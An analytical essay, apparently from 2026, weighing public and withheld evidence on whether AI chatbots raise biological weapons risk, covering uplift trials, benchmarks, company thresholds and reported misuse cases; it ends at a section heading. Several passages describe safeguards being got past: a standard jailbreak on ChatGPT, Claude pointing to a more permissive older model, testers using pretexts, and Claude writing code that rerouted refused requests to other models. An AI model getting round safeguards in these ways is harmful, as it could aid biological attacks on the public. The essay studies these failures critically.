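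Gaps in disclosure that could include such a result are much easier to document. Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report certain test findings to the government but, as Mouton and colleagues noted, not to the public. Ho and Berg found no information from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek about whether they had performed biological evaluations at all. Meta said that it had tested its Llama 4 models but gave almost no details. The undisclosed results could be alarming or unremarkable, or there may have been no test to report.

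The habit of announcing alarming summaries without data is well documented. Anthropic's statements in 2023 are the main example, and its report on Claude 3 the following year is a milder one. The company described a "minor uplift", but according to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* it did not give the sample size or make clear whether the result was statistically significant. According to DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024), RAND reported in October 2023 that AI "might" help someone build a bioweapon, and later reported that it probably couldn't. Until RAND published that correction about three months later, the public had only the more worrying report.

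The other half of the second filter, in which researchers leave null results unpublished, has less support. Neither review identifies an example, and RAND, OpenAI and Active Site all published trials whose main comparisons showed no significant effect, which counts against the idea that such results routinely go unpublished. Null results may still get less attention than frightening ones. In a post on an effective altruism forum, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, someone who had earlier shared more worrying claims wrote that it seemed "important to boost this negative result". That is only one person's impression, so it is weak evidence of an imbalance.

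Studies that become known before their results do would be the best test of which filter is at work. Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues wrote in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (2024) that researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had been assessing since July 2024 how GPT-4o could assist people with laboratory tasks. Transformer reported in February 2026 that leading AI companies were investing in their own wet-lab trials. Outsiders could list such studies, check after a year or two which had produced public results, and replace the invented publication rates above with real ones.

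### What two reviews made of the evidence

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 review by researchers at universities, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, deliberately considered only public evidence. It concluded that the chatbots and biological design tools of the time did not pose an immediate risk. For chatbots, it relied mainly on four studies. One of these, the MIT classroom exercise, had no control group. The review reported that all the studies with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase in risk, but its own table marks the significance of Anthropic's Claude 3 result as unclear. That leaves the RAND and OpenAI trials to support the claim, and both were small and tested models from 2023.

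Two small trials can justify saying that nobody had publicly demonstrated an increase in risk, but they are weak evidence for the reviewers' stronger claim that access to information through chatbots "does not meaningfully increase the risk". The reviewers were more careful elsewhere, warning that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI could increase biological risk and calling for studies of the whole chain from an attacker's intention to a release. They also argued that information is only an early step in that chain, and the low completion rates in Active Site's laboratory later supported this argument.

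Limiting a review to public evidence prevents anyone from swaying the reviewers by hinting at results they are not allowed to see. But the review is then subject to any bias in which results were made public.

Ho and Berg examined the companies' own reports and often could not work out what a test had measured. In one Anthropic trial, the internet-only score was 25% and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that, or 125%, but the company had not said whether scores could exceed 100%. Ho and Berg accepted that a company might withhold a grading rubric because publishing it could be hazardous, but they thought hazard was unlikely to explain why companies left out details such as the range of possible scores or whether the people who tested a model were experts.

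Ho and Berg suggested that the companies' incentives might be part of the explanation. A developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to add safeguards or delay a release, so it has a reason to test less thoroughly or report little. Sacks accused Anthropic of almost the reverse, exaggerating the danger, but both can be true of the same company. A developer might gain from sounding worried about future AI when it talks to legislators and calm about the model it plans to release next month. Because of these incentives, Ho and Berg thought outside testers might deserve more trust, but outside testers can also leave out details. RAND did not name the two chatbots in its study, and the UK's AI Security Institute did not name the five models in an evaluation it published in May 2024.

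## How the 2023 forecasts fared by 2026

Amodei's forecast to the Senate covered two to three years, so its window closed in July 2026. He had warned of a substantial risk that AI without guardrails could fill in all the missing knowledge for a biological attack, enabling many more people to carry one out. That combines three claims, and one can be true while another is false:

1. Models can supply the missing knowledge.
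2. Novices can turn that knowledge into success in a laboratory.
3. More people can therefore carry out attacks.

Amodei did not state the second claim, but the third depends on it unless the new attackers already have laboratory skills.

He also gave no number for "substantial". Forecasters often grade a probability with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

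Brier score = (*f* − *o*)².

If AI had not reached the capability by July 2026, a forecast of 30% would get a Brier score of 0.09 and a forecast of 70% would get 0.49, where lower is better. Amodei's word "substantial" could mean either probability, so nobody can score his judgement this way, but it is still possible to assess how much of what he described came true.

### Virology questions that resist a web search

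The best public evidence for the first claim is the Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers mainly from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released in 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, virologists with PhDs wrote and checked its 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, and designed them so that a web search would not give the answer. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while the human experts averaged 22.1%. According to Zhang et al., the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except chatbots and colleagues.

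The format exaggerates the gap. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a respondent has to pick out all the correct ones. Suppose there are six statements and someone judges each correctly with probability *a*, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is *a*⁶:

0.78⁶ ≈ 0.23 and 0.87⁶ ≈ 0.43.

So o3 could have doubled the experts' score by being only about nine percentage points more accurate on each statement. That is still impressive against specialists with internet access.

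The trend also supports Amodei, who based his forecast on extrapolation. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, and the best score on the test's text-only questions rose more than fourfold over that period. Progress continued into 2026. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of second-hand notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 57.4% on the full test.

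In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, chatbots improved novices' performance about fourfold on a related test about human pathogens, which is some evidence that novices can get such answers out of a model. But only ten people, none with a science or engineering background, took the trial's written tests.

### The trial behind Claude Opus 4's safeguards

Anthropic ran a more direct test before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and described it in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

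| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had set two thresholds for the ratio. It considered the risk acceptable at 2.8 or below and expected significant additional risk at 5 or above. Opus 4 scored below 2.8, but Anthropic judged the result close enough that it could not rule out a dangerous capability, and it switched on the stronger safeguards.

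That was a sensible decision with groups this small. If the ± figures are margins of error on the averages, the true ratio could be as low as 50/38 ≈ 1.3 or as high as 76/12 ≈ 6.3, although both extremes are unlikely. But the same uncertainty makes the trial poor evidence that Opus 4 *was* dangerous. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that the model's performance in these trials was "significantly greater" than that of Google search or earlier models. That is a fair description of the averages, but it doesn't indicate that each group had at most ten people.

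The upper threshold had a stranger problem. Ho and Berg had noticed that five times the internet-only score would be 125%. Anthropic would also have accepted a raw gain of 0.8 as a sign of significant risk, but that would have required

25% + 80% = 105%.

If scores stop at 100%, no model could have crossed the upper threshold by either route, however much it helped. In that case, the trial could have failed to rule out a dangerous level of help from Opus 4, but it could not have demonstrated one.

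Every participant also had what Anthropic called "critical failures", presumably errors that would have ruined the plan. These failures are relevant because the forecast was about *all* the missing pieces. The second-hand notes on Mythos Preview suggest the problem persisted in 2026. In a later virology trial, people using that model still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6.

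The first claim came mostly true. By the end of the forecast period, models could supply a great deal of specialised knowledge that novices struggled to find for themselves. People who did not work for the model developers produced much of the evidence for this. The public evidence does not show that any model could supply all of that knowledge, but Anthropic withheld some of its results as sensitive, and those may show otherwise.

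### From "cannot rule out" to "can"

Anthropic distinguishes between *rule-out* tests, which aim to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, and *rule-in* tests, which aim to show that it has crossed a threshold. It concentrated on rule-out tests for Opus 4 because rule-in tests are harder and usually require trials with people. A model that does well on a rule-out test has not been shown to be either safe or dangerous.

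In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, as "High" in biological capability as a precaution. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Anthropic's later statements were firmer about what its models could do. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 had high levels of knowledge in biology and chemistry, but called the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" after accounting for its safeguards. It judged that the model could not yet help even well-resourced groups with novel weapons, and called that risk low "but with substantial uncertainty". In June, in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged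 that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. In the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, published in September after the window had closed, Anthropic treated the threshold for known weapons as reached and the one for novel weapons as not reached.

The June statement is the strongest any developer made before the forecast period ended, but it concerns well-resourced teams, while Amodei had warned that many more actors would become capable of attacks. A model that makes a well-resourced team more dangerous adds to the risk without greatly increasing the number of capable actors.

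Anthropic's thresholds also changed. In 2025, its higher threshold covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme by designing new weapons, speeding up existing processes or removing technical barriers. By February 2026, the corresponding threshold concerned a *novel* weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. A model that greatly accelerated a state's work on a known pathogen might have met the first description but would not meet the second. So when Anthropic reported in 2026 that a model had not crossed the higher threshold, the statement was less reassuring than it would have been a year earlier.

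Outsiders have little evidence with which to check these judgements. Each company chose the tests, set the threshold and announced whether its own model had reached it. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic, evidently not counting OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4. Anthropic used Deloitte as an outside grader and wrote that it gave its complete assessment to the outside organisations that tested the model. Neither arrangement let the public see whether those organisations agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

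### Bench work in the forecast's window

The evidence for the second claim is much weaker. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small 2024 pilot in which eight people followed basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no detectable difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, and Anthropic suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people thought.

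The much larger trial by Hong and colleagues, which ran in the summer of 2025 as the forecast's window was opening, suggests instead that tacit knowledge is still a barrier. Only about one participant in seventeen finished the core tasks, and chatbots gave no significant benefit. The pilot and the trial are compatible if basic protocols are easy to follow but the steps for producing a virus are not. In that case, the pilot provides little evidence about the barrier that matters.

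This study is almost certainly the larger laboratory study that Anthropic announced in September 2025 it was co-sponsoring through the Frontier Model Forum. So the developers helped pay for the best evidence against their own warnings, which counts against the suspicion that they fund only research that will alarm people.

On the public evidence, the second claim was not borne out for the models available when the window opened. It remains untested for those available when the window closed, since no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. Anthropic acknowledged in the Opus 4 system card that it was unsure how uplift in a written trial translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model, which no experiment had replaced a year later.

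### A forecast with a condition attached

By early 2026, as Transformer observed, nobody had carried out a biological attack with AI's help. It is tempting to count this against the third claim, but attacks are so rare that their absence is almost uninformative. Take Righetti's estimates from the previous year, and suppose that AI had raised the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic from 0.15% to 1%. The chance of a year without one would fall only from 99.85% to 99%. Someone who began undecided about whether AI had raised the risk would, after a quiet year, put the probability at

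0.99 / (0.99 + 0.9985) ≈ 49.8%.

In the Greek news site Enikos's account of a New York Times analysis, Tom Inglesby says that nobody knows how many plots have failed, how many the authorities have stopped, or how many the plotters abandoned because the work was too difficult.

Even a reliable count of plots would not show whether Amodei's forecast was right, because it applied only if developers did not add guardrails, and they did. Anthropic added filters to the Claude Opus 4 models that scan conversations in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous content, and xAI added safeguards after the Virology Capabilities Test appeared.

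The guardrails were patchy, though, so the condition was neither met nor clearly unmet. In April 2026, biosecurity experts gave the New York Times transcripts in which widely available chatbots had answered dangerous questions in detail. One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, said that a chatbot had volunteered information he "hadn't thought to ask" for, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. The transcripts show that the guardrails sometimes failed, but like the classroom exercise of 2023, they cannot show how much a novice would gain from such answers.

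The third claim therefore remains unresolved. Its strongest public support is Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5, which concerns well-resourced groups. The company's five misuse cases from September 2026 don't settle it, since Anthropic said they were not evidence that an attack was imminent.

### Open-weight models as a test

Open-weight models come closest to the world Amodei described, because anyone can remove their safeguards. They also reduce the second obstacle, because a university could remove a model's safeguards, repeat the Opus 4 trial with many more people, and report the results without needing the developer's permission or relying on its grading.

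If such a trial found that an unguarded open-weight model gave novices a large uplift, that would support the forecast, and the best hosted models would presumably help at least as much without safeguards. A small uplift would be weaker evidence against the forecast, because the hosted models might be more capable. The trial would also need a laboratory component to test the second claim, and no controlled experiment can show how many people would attempt an attack.

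The cleanest test, a human uplift trial using open-weight models, currently has the least data. The Future of Life Institute found no human uplift trial from Meta, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI, all of which have released open-weight models. The 2023 Llama experiment came closest, but it had no internet-only group and used a model that is now very old. A useful trial would cost far less than training a new model, so the lack of one is hard to excuse, especially for people who want to restrict open weights or insist they are safe.

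### What experts thought in 2026

Experts still disagree about how much chatbots add to biosecurity risk. Enikos reports that Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the net effect of chatbots such as Claude on today's risk relatively limited. He expects that models trained directly on biological data could change this. One such model, Evo 2, produced hundreds of thousands of new genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of them led to working viruses. Inglesby sees more danger in the chatbots themselves, for much the same reason as the 2023 argument about tutors, which no laboratory result yet supports.

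Endy was describing the risk as it stood, with safeguards in place, whereas Amodei had described what would happen without them, so Endy's view is not a simple rebuttal. Endy, a sceptic, also praised Anthropic for monitoring its users, provided that the company's account was accurate. He added that condition because he could not check the account himself.

*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, published in War on the Rocks and written by someone who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, takes a position between the two camps. It argues that AI tools already let moderately skilled people modify existing viruses in dangerous ways, but that the tools cannot invent a virus from scratch and an attacker would still need access to vital parts of the biological supply chain. It also criticises some biologists with AI experience, including Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, for dismissing the threat.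 This disagreement among people who know the field is a reason to doubt claims that the question is settled.

National security experts were more worried. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 of them, and 70% believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. Amodei gave the same two-to-three-year horizon in 2023, so some of the 70% may believe that the danger is coming later than he forecast.

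### A witness with 32 references

On 17 December 2025, Pannu (2025), a physician and scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, testified to a House subcommittee in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*. She mentioned no undisclosed findings and offered no private briefing. Her written statement lists 32 references, nearly all of them public papers, benchmarks, government documents or websites, and a congressional aide could check most of her factual claims in a day or two.

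She also reported weaknesses. Chatbots outperformed expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but "reasoning" models still trailed human experts on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. AI agents remained far from replacing a human colleague on one test of computational biology, though the best models beat most experts on another, which included operating laboratory robots. She attributed claims about what biological design tools could do to their developers and outside researchers.

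However, none of her 32 references is a controlled trial that compared people using a chatbot with people using only the internet. RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published such trials by then, and the first two had found no significant effect. Hong and colleagues had not yet published the results of the most important trial, so she could not have included it. On uplift, she cited Righetti's risk estimates and wrote that information from chatbots "could potentially enable a bad actor". Her references contain a lot of evidence about what models know but very little about whether they help.

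The omission weakens her recommendations only somewhat, since most of them do not depend on chatbots. She asked Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders, control access to a narrow set of pathogen data, and authorize the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, to decide which biological models need oversight. Screening DNA orders would make sense even if chatbots gave attackers no help.

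Amodei's testimony was harder to check than Pannu's, but it is easier to compare with later events because he named a period of two to three years. Enough evidence has since appeared to conclude that he was mostly right about knowledge, while the rest of his forecast remains unproven. Pannu wrote that AI "may play an increasing role" in serious biological risks "in the coming years", which no evidence from any particular year could disprove.

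## Evidence shown only to chosen reviewers in 2026

Pannu's warning to Congress cited references that anyone could look up, but two prominent warnings in 2026 relied on material that only a few selected people had seen. In April, the New York Times described chatbot conversations that several outside experts had read but its readers could not see. In September, Anthropic published its report on five cases of biological research after two outside experts had reviewed it. Those two may have read only Anthropic's account of what its users had been doing, whereas the experts in April read what the chatbots had written.

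### The April transcripts

The New York Times obtained more than a dozen chatbot conversations from scientists, some of whom AI companies had enlisted as testers. Esvelt, who had filled the test tubes in Casagrande's box, supplied several. In one, ChatGPT explained how to spread biological material over a US city. In others, Google's Gemini ranked pathogens by the damage they could do to livestock industries, and Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin adapted from a cancer drug. A scientist in the Midwest who requested anonymity had asked Google's Deep Research tool for a protocol for a virus that once caused a pandemic, and received an 8,000-word answer. He said it contained errors but could still have significantly helped a malicious person.

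Readers got descriptions of these conversations and a few harmless phrases from them. Reporters saw more, though Esvelt apparently withheld some conversations that he considered too dangerous to share.

Relman's case was even more restricted. An AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before its release, and in the summer of 2025 the chatbot described how to make a well-known pathogen resist treatment and how to release it on a public transit system. He asked the newspaper to withhold the pathogen's name and other specifics in case they inspired an attack. The company added some safeguards after his tests. He thought they were insufficient, but a confidentiality agreement stopped him from telling the public which company or chatbot was involved. Naming the chatbot might also steer an attacker towards a weak product, but he didn't give that as his reason. The article doesn't make clear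 whether reporters read the conversation or relied on his account of it.

The newspaper shared the transcripts with seven experts in virology and biosecurity, who could check the chatbots' answers for themselves. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, said that the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine an attack, since experienced actors often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make the virus. Both comments concern planning and delivery, and neither man vouches in the article for the laboratory instructions. The article also doesn't say how many of the seven experts were alarmed.

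The reviewers also saw a selection. Esvelt has probed chatbots for years, sometimes posing as a crime writer or an ethicist, and the article does not say how often they refused him. If a chatbot refuses 99% of dangerous requests and a tester makes 500 of them, he will still collect

500 × 0.01 = 5

alarming transcripts. Five dangerous answers may be five too many, but they would mean something different if the tester had asked only six times.

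Reporters did a little testing themselves, which is the part of the story outsiders could most easily repeat. After they tried a standard jailbreak, ChatGPT discussed details of the lethal virus from the 2023 White House demonstration. Claude refused certain questions about a crop disease but suggested continuing with an older version, which then went into detail. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said the switch was intentional because older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

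### "Public" and "not actionable"

The companies replied that the answers were public information and that nobody could cause harm with them. Google said its own biology experts had reached both conclusions about Esvelt's Gemini conversations. Whether an answer is public is a separate question from whether it is harmful, since an answer made up entirely of public facts can still save an attacker months of work by assembling them.

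A comparison with a search engine would show whether the answers were public. Showing that they were harmless would require laboratory work, and the trial by Hong and colleagues gives the companies some support on novices. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, made a similar point when he compared building a virus to reassembling a Swiss watch, though he worried about AI in experienced hands. But the companies published neither kind of test for these conversations. Readers therefore can't check the companies' reassurance or the scientists' alarm, because both depend on the same unpublished pages.

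A Google spokesperson also said that the company's newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" requests, including the one for the virus protocol. If that answer was harmless, there was little reason to block it. Google might have done so as a precaution (Sanderford said that Anthropic accepted some unnecessary refusals "out of an abundance of caution"). If so, Google is less certain that the answers are harmless than its statement to the press suggests.

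Everyone in the dispute had a stake in it. The newspaper disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over copyright. Esvelt had consulted for OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wants companies to limit more types of biological information to approved users.

In one case in the same article, a public official supplied some of the evidence. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician in August 2025 and accused him of trying to extract the toxin ricin for an Islamic State attack. A lead investigator told the newspaper that the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that, according to public reports, he had looked for information that was already online. If the police are right, would-be attackers do consult chatbots. But the arrest can't show whether the AI tools got him any further than an ordinary search engine would have, because there is no control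 group for comparison.

### A demonstration for lawmakers

CivAI, a non-profit that demonstrates AI risks, was even more selective. According to TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*, its co-founder Lucas Hansen built an app that got Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce what looked like step-by-step instructions for making poliovirus and anthrax. CivAI gave about two dozen private demonstrations to lawmakers' offices, congressional committees and national security officials. Hansen also showed States Newsroom an example using a later Claude model, and said CivAI kept it private so it would not inspire anyone.

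CivAI describes its demonstrations in general as "incontrovertible" evidence because people can interact with them. That is true for the limited claim that someone can bypass a model's safeguards, provided the answer an official gets by clicking a button really comes from that model. Siddharth Hiregowdara, another co-founder, said that senior congressional staff were shocked because an AI company's lobbyists had told them two weeks earlier that guardrails prevented this. If his account is accurate, the demonstration usefully corrected a false impression.

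Interaction can't show that the instructions work. TIME's reporter wrote that he was no biologist and could not confirm them, and most congressional staff would be in the same position. Google said it could not verify the material either, because nobody had let it review the research. Hiregowdara said that independent biologists and virologists had found the steps "by and large correct", but TIME does not name them. The phrase also leaves a lot of room. If a protocol had 30 steps and each had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be

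0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21.

A trained virologist might notice and repair the errors, but a novice probably would not. In Anthropic's trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen below the company's threshold for danger. The demonstration did not measure uplift, so it does not contradict that result.

### Five cases from Anthropic's records

Anthropic's September report concerned real users. The table lists what Anthropic disclosed about each case and what it withheld besides names, institutions and countries.

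| Research | What Anthropic disclosed | What else it withheld | Its judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | A grant application to make the virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, for work at a military institute | The mutations, and which rival model received the requests Claude refused | "Highly concerning" research is under way |
| H5 avian influenza | Weeks of planning and data analysis on how the virus adapts to mammals | The exact strain and the genetic changes | A plan in its very early phases, with limited help from Claude |
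| Orthopoxviruses | A grant application on immune-evasion genes for a state-associated laboratory | The particular virus and gene | Equally useful for weakening a virus or strengthening one |
| Venom toxins | An atlas of venom molecules and a system for optimising them, in a state-supported programme | The animals, the toxins, and the source of concerns about the country | An explicit medical goal, but the atlas could also yield harmful compounds |
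| Bacterial toxin and viral protein | Computer redesign of toxins for a national programme | The toxin and the virus | Largely therapeutic in framing, but usable for toxic agents too |

News reports disagreed about whether Anthropic had named the agents. Volz wrote that it had not disclosed them, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* repeated this directly after describing the chikungunya research. The confusion comes from Anthropic's own text, in which the company says it is withholding "the specific biological agents or research techniques involved" and then names the chikungunya virus, H5 influenza and the orthopoxviruses.

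The reasons given for withholding are also incomplete. Besides the scientists' safety, Volz mentions the company's uncertainty about their aims. Both are good reasons to hide a person or an institution, but less obviously reasons to hide a country, and Anthropic named countries for all six conventional-weapons cases in the same report. A likely explanation is that few laboratories in a given country do this work, so naming the country and the virus would identify the scientists, but Anthropic did not say this.

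Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic included details that outsiders could check. It listed web domains and a network address linked to a dating-app scam, and noted that Microsoft had described one of the Russian espionage techniques in July. It gave no comparable details for the biology cases.

### What "blocked" meant

Many headlines announced that Anthropic had blocked the research. Its filters had in fact stopped rather little of it.

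The chikungunya case came closest. In May, a filter blocked a request for help with the grant application. Investigators then found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from regions where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed government authorities and the affected AI companies. The operator returned within days and began sending sensitive biology requests to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code that redirected these requests, because the operator had described the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. Claude also helped edit later write-ups of the chikungunya research.

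Anthropic inferred from those write-ups that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. It also noted that the write-ups described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function, whereas the grant had proposed gains. The researchers may have been disguising their work, or the work may have changed. A virologist might be able to tell which from the manuscripts, but nobody can tell from the report alone.

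In the influenza case, the filters limited the researcher to weak models, but the work continued. In the orthopoxvirus case they did not intervene, and Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The two toxin projects went "largely unimpeded" because Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices away from known weapons. When the company banned the last two accounts in May, it cited access from an unsupported region, so the bans do not show that it had concluded the biology was dangerous.

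These admissions make the report more credible in one respect, because a company that wanted only to advertise its safeguards would have left most of them out. They also support the report's argument for verified access, since a filter can't detect a user's intentions. Anthropic may have included them partly to strengthen that argument.

Coverage made the cases sound more certain than the report did:

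- Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* turned possible support for weapons into weapons research in its headline.
- Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* described all 35 research efforts in the company's 30-day search as potentially concerning. Anthropic had called most of them ordinary civilian science.
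- CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the five cases "provide evidence of capability". Anthropic had written that about its laboratory-style tests of models, as a contrast with the cases.
- Gounder wrote that the orthopoxvirus researcher wanted viruses that could better dodge immune defences. The application proposed to find an immune-evasion gene and confirm that deleting it made the virus weaker in mice, although the knowledge could serve either purpose.

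Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* was more careful. It cited NBC's report that Anthropic had found no concrete instance of nefarious intent.

### What Weber and Monarez reviewed

The two outside experts who reviewed the report before its release were Andrew Weber and Susan Monarez. Volz does not say who chose them, or that they saw anything beyond the report. Anthropic may have recruited them, or the newspaper may have shown them an advance copy and asked for comment, as newspapers commonly do. In the second case, they would be more independent of Anthropic but would have had even less opportunity to examine its evidence.

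Both are well qualified to judge the research described in the report. Weber was responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama. Monarez is a microbiologist who oversaw a review of national biosecurity preparedness in the same administration and briefly ran the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Their reactions are decent evidence that the research, as Anthropic described it, would worry a specialist. If they read only the report, they could not know whether it described the conversations fairly, whether Anthropic identified the institutions correctly, or what was left out.

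Weber and Monarez both made stronger claims than the company did. Weber described the scientists as weapons developers, and Monarez said the findings supported concerns that "bad actors" were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building harmful pathogens. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz about the chikungunya case: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

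Weber told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea "continue to develop prohibited biological weapons" and that the United States must deny their researchers access to these models. Anthropic's biology section does not tie any of the five cases to those countries. Weber may have been told more than the public was, or he may have made the connection from his own knowledge. His remark would add to the evidence about these scientists if he had learned the countries in confidence, but not if he was guessing from the list of places where Claude is unavailable, and readers cannot tell which he did.

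The step from a state with a weapons programme to a particular scientist who works for it is a large one. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 50 state-linked groups doing this sort of biology in such a country works on weapons. Hiding one's location sounds like a strong clue, but everyone who uses Claude from a blocked country has to hide it, so the clue leaves the probability at 2%. Deliberate vagueness about what one is studying, as in the fifth case, is more informative. If weapons groups are five times as likely as others to behave that way, the probability becomes

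5 / (5 + 49) ≈ 9%.

That is high enough to justify an investigation, and perhaps a ban, but far too low to call someone a weapons developer.

Koblentz told Gounder that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but it can also come from scientists who want the best available tools for their careers. He said a military institute isn't proof of one either, because the US military also studies infectious diseases that threaten its troops. An anonymous expert in AI and biosecurity told Gounder that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as their American and European colleagues.

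Anthropic's own framing is compatible with Weber's reading. The company argued that sophisticated actors exploit the dual-use nature of biology to keep "plausible deniability", and recalled that most scientists in the Soviet programme Biopreparat thought they were doing basic or defensive work. This history shows that research can look innocent and still serve a weapons programme. But if weapons research and ordinary research both look innocent, appearance can't distinguish them, and suspicion has to rest on the kind of evidence Koblentz asked for, most of which Anthropic withheld.

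Anthropic took two positions in 2026 that are in some tension. In April, Sanderford dismissed Esvelt's toxin recipe by saying there was "an enormous difference" between plausible text and what someone would need to act. In September, the company presented help with grant applications and data analysis as a matter for governments. The positions are compatible because the September users were working scientists, some with access to laboratories, who could do much more with an answer than a novice could. Some tension remains because Anthropic chose the September transcripts itself, whereas other people chose the ones it had played down.

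### The share offering and the silence of governments

WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story, pointed out that the report appeared two days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, while Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asked whether that week's AI warnings in general were a ploy to raise the value of a coming share offering. She did not know, and guessed that the truth was "somewhere in the middle of it all". Tom's Hardware compared AI companies' announcements of how clever their products are to elevator music, but found this report more insightful than most.

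The suspicion is reasonable, since a warning that Claude can accelerate serious biology also advertises Claude. The dates are weak evidence for it. Anthropic had published similar threat reports in March, August and November 2025, so another was due, and a report that its own customers had evaded its controls for months is awkward to show investors. But the gap since November was ten months, longer than either earlier gap, and Anthropic had found or banned four of the five biology cases by May. An investigation can easily take four months, but Anthropic could also have spent that time waiting for a convenient moment.

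Inglesby credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them, but objected that both efforts were voluntary. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies were making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban "superintelligent" AI, similarly said that "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". His complaint about voluntary safeguards holds even if all five projects were civilian, but by referring to "weapons of mass destruction" he assumes that they were not.

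A government could settle some of this. Anthropic says it gave its findings on the chikungunya platform to government authorities, who could compare the names with the scientists' publications, their funding and secret intelligence. But neither Anthropic's report nor the articles by Volz and the Associated Press quote an official confirming the findings. Days later, Sanger and Volz reported in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that there had been "almost no substantive response" in Washington to the recent warnings about AI as a whole.

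## Secret evidence that did not hold up, from yellow rain to Iraq's mobile laboratories

If an official did confirm Anthropic's findings, the confirmation would probably rest on secret intelligence, which the public could not examine either. The United States has made at least two grave accusations about biological or toxin weapons based on secret evidence and then failed to substantiate them. In 1981 it accused the Soviet Union of supplying poisons that its allies used on villages in Southeast Asia. In 2003 it told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. Both times, people inside the government had doubts, most of which became public years later.

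### From refugee camps to West Berlin

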